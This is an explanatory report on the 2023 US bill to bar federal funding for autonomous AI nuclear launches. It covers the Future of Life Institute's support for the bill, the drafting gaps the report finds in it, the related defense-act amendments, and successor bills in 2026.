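# The Future of Life Institute's support for the 2023 bill against nuclear launch by AI

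## What the April 2023 bill would have prohibited

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 was a bill in the US Congress that would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck announced it in April 2023, and it became H.R. 2894 in the House and S. 1394 in the Senate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns and makes grants on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, backed the bill, which did not pass.

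### Who can order a launch, and where AI could enter

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Military advisers may give counsel, but once the President has decided, their job is to transmit the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command. The President also does not need Congress to agree, as the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks nuclear forces, noted from an earlier edition of the primer. The legal basis for this authority is less clear. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in the President's role as Commander in Chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, starting with a National Security Council paper of 1948. On either account, sole authority settles who decides, but not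 how much of the work before and after the decision a machine may do, or whether a President could hand the decision to a machine in advance.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) does that work. It consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform the President and carry launch orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In outline, the response to an attack would start with infrared satellites detecting the missile launches and ground radars tracking the missiles. A warning system would combine the data, drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physics (such as radar and infrared), so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. The President would join an emergency conference with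 the Secretary of Defense and other advisers. If the President ordered a strike, the order would go to bombers, missile silos and, through relay aircraft, submarines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, names several points along the chain where AI could be used: early warning and communications, decision support, and automated retaliatory launch. It rates better communications and decision-support tools as relatively low risk and probably stabilizing, though in need of more research, but states that automated retaliation is "highly risky and should be avoided". The paper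 also considers nuclear weapons that would navigate and identify targets by themselves, and concludes that a ban on fully autonomous ones makes sense until people understand the technology better.

### The policy in force in April 2023

When the sponsors announced their bill, the Pentagon already had a one-sentence rule on the subject. In a passage on accidental and unauthorized launch, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the commitment includes the warning and advice that reach the President as well as the launch itself.

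The sentence matched advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the defense act for fiscal year 2019. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, include this in the next posture review, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. It reasoned that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country has a reason to automate its launch systems if it fears its rivals are automating theirs, and loses that reason if it trusts that they are not. The commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilizing. But it rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, and it wanted AI to help with early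 warning, for example by checking one sensor's detection against others to weed out false alarms.

On February 16, 2023, two months before the bill, the Secretary of State issued a political declaration on military AI. It said that all states "should" keep "human control and involvement" in the same range of nuclear actions, but did not require them to.

None of this was law. A posture review is the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review* reports that four successive presidents, up to Joe Biden, each produced one early in office. A president can use it to change declared policy or to add and retire weapons, and Congress does not vote on it. For example, the 2018 review introduced a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, and the 2022 review cancelled the program. A later administration could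 drop the human-in-the-loop sentence in the same way, or just not repeat it. To undo a statute, a president needs both chambers of Congress to pass a repeal.

The Pentagon also had a directive covering all autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called 3000.09. It does not ban autonomous weapons and has no rule specific to nuclear weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the government to limit those waivers and to adopt a national law. The directive is relevant to the bill mainly because the sponsors took their central definition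 from it.

### The bill, clause by clause

The text Markey filed, the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), is five pages long. It opens with nine findings, which give Congress's reasons but impose no requirements. Three of them quote the posture review, the commission and the State Department declaration. Others cite the directive's definition of an autonomous weapons system, a treaty rule against indiscriminate weapons, commanders' duty to reduce harm to civilians, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack compassion and judgment. The last two describe the effects of a large nuclear war, from firestorms to crop failure, and call human control and human legal judgment essential in nuclear command.

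(The first finding contains a small muddle. It cites the directive of November 2012, which the Pentagon had cancelled and reissued in January 2023, but gives the definition in the newer wording. The 2012 text had "human operator", as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* shows; the 2023 text has plain "operator", which its glossary defines as a person. Nothing turns on this, because the binding part of the bill points to whichever version is in effect on the day of enactment.)

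The next provision is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion. It states that lethal autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law, and that AI should not make "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The second statement has the broadest wording in the bill, but a sense of Congress has no legal force.

The binding part of the bill is section 4, which would have made it unlawful for any federal agency to spend money on using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control either for launching a nuclear weapon or for selecting or engaging the targets of a launch. The targeting clause would have covered a system that chose the target and left the launch to a crew. The prohibition applied to funds for "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have had to renew it annually, and unlike the Pentagon's directive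 it had no waiver. However, it covered only the "use" of such a system, so an agency could apparently have built or tested one lawfully as long as it never used it.

How much section 4 forbids depends on two definitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". The phrase "not subject to meaningful human control" therefore exempts hardly any autonomous weapons systems, because a system that selects and engages targets by itself doesn't meet the bill's definition of human control.

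Two kinds of weapon might be exempt. Some weapons have both an autonomous mode and a mode in which operators choose the targets, and a crew that used only the latter would arguably have the control the bill requires. The other kind runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive counts such a system as autonomous. The sponsors did not specify whether the power to stop a system amounts to control of target selection. A government lawyer could argue that it does, but a person with only that power does not select the targets.

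The ban is close to total for anything that counts as an autonomous weapons system, but many systems do not count, including decision-support software, which assesses a situation or recommends options but leaves the decision to a person. The definition covers only weapon systems, and the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. The bill would have allowed a program that combined radar and satellite data to alert the President that an attack was under way. It would also have allowed one that ranked the options for a response, even if the President had ten minutes and simply took the top one. The bill would have codified only part of the Pentagon's existing policy, although its sponsors announced that it would codify that policy. Section 4 has no counterpart to the posture review's commitment on "informing" the President.

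A less obvious gap concerns timing. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is *semi*-autonomous, even if the weapon itself handles the "timing of when to fire". AI Frontiers points out that nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners choose in advance. Suppose the military built an automatic retaliation system, gave it a target list that officers had approved, and set it to fire when sensors reported nuclear explosions on US soil. Because people chose every target, the system looks semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even though the machine would decide when to fire. If so, section 4 would not apply to it. The bill's definition of human control does mention time, but that test applies only to systems that already count as autonomous. An agency or a court might read the text more broadly in light of the sense of Congress,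 but the drafting leaves doubt about automatic retaliation, the case most people would expect such a law to cover. Lieu's later *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring human control for the launch of any nuclear weapon, whatever kind of system launches it.

Section 4 fixes the directive's definition as of the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by changing that definition.

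### Was the bill redundant?

Adi Robertson's article for The Verge, *Lawmakers propose banning AI from singlehandedly launching nuclear weapons*, carried the line "Yes, this is already banned" under its headline. Fox News reported in July 2023 that senior military leaders believed they were already following the principle. Mikael Thalen's *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke* quoted Ian Stewart, director of a nonproliferation research center, calling the risk "generally overplayed".

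The commentary in AI Frontiers goes further and argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch, with or without a ban. An AI in charge of nuclear weapons would have to withstand false data from enemies, which has proved very hard, and it would have no data from real nuclear wars to learn from. Elected leaders would not give up the gravest decision of their careers, and voters would punish them if they did. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. Militaries also have little use for the idea, since AI is useful for finding and striking thousands of moving targets, which nuclear planning does not involve. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

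This is persuasive as a near-term forecast, but it accounts less well for leaders who distrust their subordinates. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted that a government might automate because its leaders trust machines more than people to execute launch orders. An autocrat who wants to keep all the power has, if anything, more reason to automate, since an automatic system cannot refuse his instructions. And if no American president would ever want such a system, a law against it would do no harm. The objection shows that the bill might have done little good, but it doesn't show that the bill was a bad idea.

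The sponsors' main reply was that policy could change. Their press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy", and Lieu promised human control "no matter what happens in the future". The Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, endorsed the bill on similar grounds, calling codification "one more necessary step". This reply mostly succeeds, because "already banned" overstates what existed in April 2023, which was one sentence in a document that the next administration could replace. There is some constitutional doubt about how firmly a statute would hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* reports that the Congressional Research Service considers it unresolved whether Congress can limit the President's power to launch. The 2023 bill was probably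 less open to this doubt than most such proposals, since it left the President free to order a launch and ruled out only one means of carrying it out.

The other reply was that an American commitment could lead Russia and China to make similar ones. Robertson reported that the sponsors cited the commission's hope for this, and Stewart, despite his doubts about the risk, also thought a considered approach could persuade adversaries to follow. A statute should carry more weight abroad than a posture review, because rivals know that the next president cannot discard it alone. But in late 2024 Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, even though the bill had not passed. AI Frontiers argues that the agreement required little of either leader, because neither would have considered giving AI that authority anyway. Neither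 an American statute nor Xi's word could show other governments what the software in a country's command posts does.

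## Why FLI supported the bill, and what more it asked for

FLI appears never to have formally endorsed the 2023 bill. Other groups did, including the Council for a Livable World, which announced on May 3, 2023 that it was "proud to endorse wholeheartedly" the legislation. FLI's May 2023 newsletter, Jones's *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (2023), has one neutral line that seems to refer to the bill, about lawmakers wanting to stop the government from delegating launch decisions to AI. The sponsors' press release, as Framingham Source reprinted it, names no endorsing groups. *AI Convergence*, the web page that gathers FLI's work on AI and nuclear weapons, does not mention the bill.

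FLI's clearest public show of support came in November 2023, when it hosted two of the bill's sponsors at the Capitol to discuss the bill. FLI also published arguments for a rule very close to the bill's. This was support in the sense of promoting the bill and the idea behind it. But FLI wanted much more than the bill offered, and most of its reasons for worrying about AI in nuclear command concern uses that the bill would have allowed.

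### From a short film to the Capitol

On July 17, 2023, FLI released *Artificial Escalation*, a short fictional film set in 2032. The United States and China have both put AI throughout their nuclear command systems, hoping to give commanders better intelligence and more time to decide. According to FLI's web page for the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders instead discover that everything has sped up, and they have little time to work out what is happening or prevent a catastrophe.

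People take part in the decisions throughout the film, but they defer to the machine. In *‘Artificial Escalation’*, an op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, FLI's leaders wrote that most stories about losing control of AI involve either a rogue system or a malicious user. They considered a third route the most realistic, in which people willingly hand over control "under the illusion that they still have it". They therefore rejected the idea that a human in the loop is enough.

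That month, FLI published a primer, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023). It reviews other people's work and has a disclaimer that it does not reflect FLI's policy positions, so the options it lists are not FLI's demands. But its description of human control is nearly the same as the bill's, and both use the phrase "time, location, and manner of use". The primer adds "the ultimate decision to deploy" and excludes arrangements that give people only an "ancillary" or oversight role.

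Those additions would have closed two gaps in the bill. Being able to stop a system would not have counted as control. The standard would also have ruled out automatic retaliation, because it applies to every decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever kind of system is involved.

The primer calls human control of this kind "absolutely necessary" but not sufficient. It lists further options, including bans on fully autonomous systems and automated retaliation, and strict regulation of AI in early warning and decision support. The primer draws heavily on NTI's paper but is more cautious about decision support, which NTI rates as low-risk.

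At the Capitol event on November 15, 2023, FLI screened the film, and then Hamza Chaudhry, who worked on policy at FLI, moderated a discussion of the bill with Markey and Lieu. FLI's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* said FLI was "honoured to host" the two sponsors, but did not urge readers or Congress to pass the bill. The same newsletter gives some idea of why FLI used a film. It announced FLI's annual award for the makers of *WarGames* and *The Day After*, two 1983 films that FLI credited with raising awareness of nuclear war and prompting world leaders to act.

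The day before the screening, FLI published a policy brief with its own recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023). The brief doesn't name the bill either, but it gives the fullest account of why FLI wanted limits on AI in NC3.

### Why a human decision may not be enough

Chaudhry and Klein first argue that AI systems would have too few real examples to learn from. Countries have used nuclear weapons only twice, in conditions very unlike today's, so developers would have to rely on simulations. They add that the simulations would themselves involve guesswork, because no country knows the full extent of an adversary's capabilities. This argument is stronger against software that predicts an enemy's intentions than against software that spots missiles, since satellites can observe plenty of test flights and space launches.

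Chaudhry and Klein doubt that people would catch an error in the software, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They argue that if an AI system reported that an adversary had launched a nuclear weapon, the people receiving the report would be unlikely to challenge it, whether or not it was true. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, but the brief offers little evidence for it, only a general reference to studies and a BBC News article about trust in machines.

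In at least one real case, people identified a false alarm in time. Jones recounts that a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars in May 1967. The Air Force believed the Soviets were jamming them and began preparing nuclear-armed aircraft for launch, until scientists worked out the real cause. But diagnosing a radar fault is easier than overruling a program whose reasoning nobody can follow.

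Simulated wars in which AI models resort to nuclear weapons have added to the worry. The Improve the News Foundation, a news aggregator, summarizes one reaction to these studies as a fear that human oversight could shrink to rubber-stamping whatever a system recommends. The simulations are weak evidence for that fear because they test what a model does when it makes the choices, while Chaudhry and Klein's argument depends on how a person responds to a model's advice.

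They also argue that a skeptical President might have no way to check, because researchers cannot yet trace how advanced AI systems reach their conclusions and missiles arrive within minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before the incoming missiles land, can leave only minutes to decide, but that leaders have days or weeks in other scenarios. A President willing to wait and see whether the warheads arrived would not need to trust the software. The argument therefore supports taking weapons off high alert at least as much as restricting AI, and the primer does list lower alert levels among its options.

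In the last step, two countries each have AI systems advising their commanders, and each system reacts to moves that the other side's system recommended. These reactions can escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. Leaders who believe that the enemy is deciding at machine speed will also feel pressure to defer to their own machines. Chaudhry and Klein call this "artificial escalation". The op-ed compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms drove the stock market down in under an hour.

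The comparison is only partly apt because trading programs can buy and sell without human approval. Requiring a person to order every nuclear launch breaks the loop at the final step, which counts in the bill's favor. The earlier steps could still run at machine speed, through conventional weapons and the advice that reaches the President. A slower version of the same problem can arise in peacetime. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that fear of being left behind may push a country to automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch-on-warning.

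The brief also describes dangers that don't require AI inside NC3 and that the bill would not have addressed. Better surveillance could make a country fear losing its mobile missile launchers and tempt it to use them while it still could. AI could also help hackers attack command systems, or produce a convincing fake video suggesting that a strike was coming.

### A false alarm that complies with the bill

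An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap is. Suppose that on any given day, the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in a million, and an AI warning system that never misses a real attack has a one in ten thousand chance of raising a false alarm. Over a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

The system in this example is very reliable by ordinary standards. It raises a false alarm once in about 27 years, so an officer could work with it for a whole career and never see it fail. That kind of record leads people to trust a machine. But when the alarm sounds, there is no attack in about 99 cases out of 100. If the President believes the alarm, chooses targets and orders a launch, the order still complies with the bill, because a person made every choice that the bill reserves for people.

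The 1% depends heavily on the circumstances. In a crisis so grave that the daily chance of attack was one in a thousand, the same alarm would be real about 91% of the time. (Crises can also produce more false alarms. In November 1983 Soviet intelligence took movements in a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, as possible signs of an imminent nuclear strike.)

A second sensor changes the result even more. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in ten thousand, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days. If the daily chance of attack is again taken as one in a million, an alarm from both would be real about 99% of the time. The existing two-source practice provides this benefit, but a program that merged the two streams of data could remove it, because a single mistake in the program might look like agreement between the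 sensors. The primer lists two relevant safeguards that the bill did not contain: leaders should not decide to launch on a single source of information, and human intelligence should verify the decision.

FLI did not explain in its brief or newsletters why it promoted a bill that leaves all this out, but there is a decent case for passing the narrow ban first. Hardly anyone defends letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so Congress could forbid it without settling what to do about warning software. That question is harder because good software might reduce false alarms. In the example, cutting them tenfold would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1% to about 9%, and a law that kept such software out could make war more likely. The narrow ban would also have dealt with the worst case, a machine that acted on every false alarm. Even a President who believed nine out of ten false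 alarms would be safer. And once a statute contained the phrase "meaningful human control", later laws could have applied it to more of NC3.

The best argument against the bill comes from FLI's own op-ed. If people are most likely to lose control while believing they still have it, a law certifying that a human is in charge could strengthen that false belief. AI Frontiers raises a similar concern about priorities. It expects AI to make human miscalculation more likely, and wants governments to work on that instead of on machines that start wars by themselves. Both are good reasons to do more than pass the ban, but weak reasons to oppose it.

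### What FLI wanted beyond the bill

Chaudhry and Klein asked for meaningful human control "at each step in the decision-making process". They wanted people to understand the criteria used by any AI system in NC3, and they wanted the military to avoid advanced AI wherever a safer alternative existed. They thought involving people only at the "tail-end" was unlikely to prevent escalation. The bill's requirement applied mainly to that stage, when someone chooses the targets and orders the launch.

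FLI also wanted a law requiring meaningful human control over any potentially lethal use of force, conventional or nuclear. It argued that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was not enough because its wording could allow very little human judgment and new leadership could rewrite it, as the bill's sponsors had warned could happen with nuclear policy.

The brief's most ambitious request, which did not concern AI, was for the United States to renounce first strikes by declaring that it would never start a nuclear conflict. Chaudhry and Klein reasoned that a clear pledge would make misunderstandings less likely. It would also help other governments recognize fake intelligence about an American attack, since such intelligence would contradict declared policy. This would work only if rivals believed the pledge, and it would have been a much bigger change than anything in the bill.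 According to the primer, only China and India have a no-first-use policy.

In its brief, FLI also recommended hotlines between rival powers, stricter testing before the military buys AI, and research into countering automation bias. It called for licensing advanced civilian AI as well, arguing that a commercial system could produce the disinformation or cyberattack that sets off a crisis.

In June 2024, FLI published *Turning Vision into Action*, its response to a Senate working group's plan for AI legislation. It asked Congress to keep nuclear launch systems independent of CJADC2, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors from all the military services in one network. The op-ed had already given a reason for this, that a failure in one connected system can spread to the rest. FLI also wanted Congress to write the Pentagon's directive into law, with "meaningful human control" as the standard.

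FLI also proposed banning the use of AI in defense operations unless it reached "five-digit accuracy". If that means being right 99.999% of the time, the standard would be a weak safeguard for nuclear warning. A system that gave a false alarm on one day in 100,000 would meet it, yet in the invented example above, about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

By 2025 FLI was putting more emphasis on agreements between governments. In February it published the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The framework includes principles for using AI in NC3, a prohibition on "offensive AI capacities", voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration. In its web summary, FLI adds that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council should hold regular technical meetings, and that their senior leaders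 should meet at least every two years.

The title marks a change of tone from late 2023, when FLI described its work as "advocating against the integration" of AI and NC3. The framework accepts that some integration will happen and tries to set rules for it. The substance changed less, since the 2023 brief also allowed some AI in NC3 under strict conditions. Critics of such agreements object that nobody can verify limits on military AI, so a country that accepts them restrains only itself. The primer repeats the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's reply that unverifiable pledges can still be stabilizing. This is plausible for automated launch, but less convincing for decision-support software, where a country might gain a real advantage by cheating.

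FLI also paid for research by others. In September 2024, it gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risks, including nuclear ones, according to the Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The Federation used the money to hold a roundtable on NC3 in February 2025, and summarized the discussion in *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). A year later, the two organizations held another expert roundtable, which was the basis for the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They closed the project in May 2026 with a final report, *Converging Risks* (2026).

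The roundtable reports give the findings of the Federation and the experts it invited. FLI's funding does not make their recommendations FLI's positions, but it means the Federation's agreement with FLI is not independent confirmation of FLI's views.

Nuclear weapons have been less prominent in FLI's recent policy papers. In late 2026 FLI's *Policy and Research* page still listed the intersection of AI and nuclear risk among its projects, but the four latest papers on the page were about AI personhood, child safety, companies' liability for catastrophes, and enforcement of European AI rules. On December 4, 2026, FLI published a proposal by Chaudhry, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing of AI systems before use and ban the most dangerous ones. The proposal's summary mentions cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons.

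## What happened to the bill in Congress

Neither version of the 2023 bill got out of committee. Lieu, Buck and Beyer introduced H.R. 2894 on April 26, 2023, and the House sent it to the Armed Services Committee, with a second referral to Foreign Affairs. Markey introduced S. 1394 on May 1, and the Senate sent it to its own Armed Services Committee the same day. Neither chamber's timeline lists any later action, including a hearing, a markup (the session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) or a floor vote.

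The House and Senate versions were almost the same, and their binding sections had the same effect. The House version left out the 2012 date that Markey's Senate version wrongly attached to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system.

### Cosponsors and the end of the 118th Congress

In the House, 25 members joined Lieu as cosponsors, 20 Democrats and 5 Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The names on LegiScan, another tracker, match that count. The Republicans were Buck, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Marcus Molinaro of New York and Zachary Nunn of Iowa. The Democrats ranged from Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib, on the party's left, to Chrissy Houlahan and Seth Moulton, both military veterans.

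Markey had three cosponsors in the U.S. Senate: the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. No Republican senator signed on, so the bill was bipartisan only in the House. Its supporters made up about 6% of the House and 4% of the Senate.

Both versions of the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, because a bill expires if the two chambers have not passed it by the end of a two-year Congress. (LegiScan still lists H.R. 2894 as "pending" in committee, but that only reflects the last recorded action.) Anyone who wanted to continue had to introduce a new bill and sign up supporters again.

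The public record contains no explanation for the bill's failure. Most bills die in committee, and a committee doesn't have to explain why it didn't act. Party control isn't an obvious explanation either. Five Republicans had signed on in the House, which their party controlled. Markey's fellow Democrats controlled the Senate and led the committee that had his bill.

### The attempt to use the defense act

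The sponsors also tried to attach their rule to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Because Congress passes this defense policy law every year, a measure that would stall as a separate bill can become law as part of it. The House Armed Services Committee had already added AI provisions to its version for fiscal year 2024, including a process to ensure "responsible development and use" of AI.

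Lieu proposed an amendment backed by six cosponsors of the bill. In *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, Kasperowicz (2023) named them as Republicans Ciscomani and Nunn and Democrats Houlahan, Moulton, Tlaib and Beyer.

Lieu's first version of the amendment, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives and dated June 29, made the Secretary of Defense responsible for keeping every nuclear launch under "meaningful human control", which it defined as the bill had. This requirement covered automatic retaliation, where the bill had a gap. Unlike the bill, the amendment did not mention autonomous weapons or spending.

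The amendment would have required the Secretary of Defense to ensure, even in peacetime, that the launch systems themselves needed a person's control, whereas the bill restricted only the use of a system. The amendment did not bind other federal agencies, but this mattered little because the Pentagon would launch the weapons.

On July 10 Lieu filed a revision that kept the duty but deleted the definition. The revised text does not explain the deletion. Without a definition, the Secretary would have had to decide what counted as meaningful human control, a phrase that the Pentagon's directive does not use. The Secretary could have concluded that existing practice was good enough, or that a person with the power to stop a launch had sufficient control.

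The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments the House will debate, so filing one does not guarantee a vote. Members had filed 1,502 that year, a record according to ExchangeMonitor's *Record 1500 NDAA amendments include deadline extension for plutonium pit production* (2023). The committee's first list, in its *H.R. 2670*, has more than 180 entries, none with Lieu or Ciscomani as lead sponsor.

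The committee did allow an amendment from Buck on overlapping AI offices in the Pentagon and one from Byron Donalds of Florida encouraging the armed forces to use AI and other new technology. James McGovern, the committee's senior Democrat, had cosponsored the 2023 bill, but Republicans held the majority.

Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts offered a proposal that would have gone further than Lieu's. It would have required the Pentagon to follow the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI, Kasperowicz reported. Because that declaration extends to "informing" nuclear decisions, Lynch's amendment would have covered warning and advice, which the bill did not. The amendment is not on the committee's first list, where Lynch's only entry concerns suicide prevention.

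A day after the first list, the committee reported a second resolution, which put 80 more amendments before the House, according to the Congressional Record (2023). An amendment left off the first list could therefore still come before the House. But the act that Congress passed in December did not contain Lieu's requirement.

Markey's office said he had filed more than a dozen amendments to the defense act in the Senate, one of them based on the 2023 bill. Fox News (2023) reported that the package would also have advanced disarmament and moved money from nuclear weapons development to vaccine research. Fox described the AI amendment as prohibiting "the use of AI" in launch decisions, which, taken literally, would rule out software that advises the President. The 2023 bill allowed such software, so the description was probably imprecise.

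Markey urged colleagues to vote for the amendment. On July 27 the Senate passed its version of the defense act, which Markey voted against. In his office's *Senator Markey votes against wasteful nearly trillion dollar defense package* (2023), he called the act's $886 billion total "a ridiculous dollar figure that the military does not need".

Negotiators from the two chambers met on November 29 to agree on a single text and filed it on December 6, according to the legislative history on LegiPlex (2023). Warren, one of Markey's three cosponsors, was among the Senate's negotiators. The act became law on December 22 with no ban on autonomous nuclear launch, and Congress did not legislate on AI in nuclear command until the following year's act.

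FLI's most visible push came too late to influence floor amendments to the defense act. When FLI hosted Markey and Lieu at the Capitol on November 15, both chambers had already passed their versions of the act, and the Senate appointed its negotiators that same day. The bill itself still had more than a year left before it lapsed.

Lieu had meanwhile tried a third approach, drafting an amendment to the annual defense spending bill on September 11. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) was a single sentence that barred the use of that bill's money to launch a nuclear weapon "without meaningful human control". Like the original bill, it prohibited funding, but it covered only one year's money, so Lieu would have had to get it passed again every year.

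| Text | Type of rule | Launches covered | Human choice of targets | Definition of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 bill | Permanent spending ban for all agencies | Those by an autonomous weapons system | Required | Yes |
| Lieu's defense act amendment, June 29 | Duty on the Secretary of Defense | All | Required through the definition | Yes |
| The same amendment, revised July 10 | Duty on the Secretary of Defense | All | Not mentioned | No |
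| Lieu's spending amendment, September 11 | One-year spending ban | All | Not mentioned | No |

Over the summer, Lieu's proposals came to cover more launches but became vaguer about what a person would have to control. The June 29 text was the strongest of the four because it covered every launch and still defined human control.

### Other supporters, and the doubters

FLI was one of several outside supporters, and others were more explicit in their support. The Council for a Livable World endorsed the bill through its executive director, John Tierney, who had served nine terms in the House. Tierney urged former colleagues in both parties to sign on "quickly and enthusiastically". He also linked the bill to keeping a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process", which is more than the bill's binding section would have required.

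Kai Bird, who co-wrote the J. Robert Oppenheimer biography *American Prometheus*, endorsed the bill after meeting Markey in July 2023. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, based largely on that book, opened the same week. Bird told the press that the bill would signal to the world that the United States would "never take the reckless step of automating" its nuclear command, Fox News reported. His endorsement came four months before FLI's event, while the Senate was still working on the defense act.

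Open opposition is harder to find. Fox News covered the amendments three times that July and quoted no member of Congress against them. The published doubts came from outside Congress and were about whether the bill was needed. Ian Stewart, for example, thought the risk was overplayed. Members' silence is weak evidence of agreement, because without a hearing or committee vote, those who disliked the bill never had to say so.

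The Pentagon's view is also less clear than the coverage suggested. Kasperowicz reported that military leaders already followed the principle, based on remarks from AI advisers at US Central Command. The advisers said they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options, with people making the final *tactical* decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East, while Strategic Command is responsible for the nuclear forces. The remarks are consistent with the Pentagon's nuclear policy, but they are not a Pentagon position on the bill.

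### Related bills in 2026

The sponsors appear not to have reintroduced the 2023 bill in the Congress that began in January 2025. The closest successor is S. 4113, a 2026 Senate bill. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also restrict the department's use of AI for domestic surveillance and for lethal force.

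The 2023 bill had "artificial intelligence" in its title, but its binding section applied to autonomous weapons systems, whether or not they used AI. S. 4113, the newer bill, applies to AI, so it would cover an AI system that launched missiles at targets officers had approved in advance, a case the 2023 bill probably missed. It might not cover a simple automatic trigger that fired when enough sensors detected explosions, because a lawyer could argue that such a device is not AI. S. 4113 also prohibits only "executing" a launch, while the 2023 bill would have stopped autonomous systems from selecting nuclear targets too.

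The tone has also changed. The 2023 bill opened with the dangers of nuclear war and robots' inability to show compassion, whereas S. 4113 opens with a statement that the Defense Department must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead militarily.

Beyer, one of the original House sponsors, has moved to a broader bill. On July 17, 2026, he introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. It would cover any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Its scope is closer than the 2023 bill's to what FLI requested in its November 2023 brief, a law on all lethal force.

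The standard of control in Beyer's new bill looks weaker, however. The Pentagon would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the word "or" suggests that oversight alone would be enough. That would fall short of the standard in FLI's primer, and probably of the 2023 bill's. The new bill does add one safeguard by requiring commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, at least for an initial period. Both 2026 bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

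## What the defense acts have put into law since 2024

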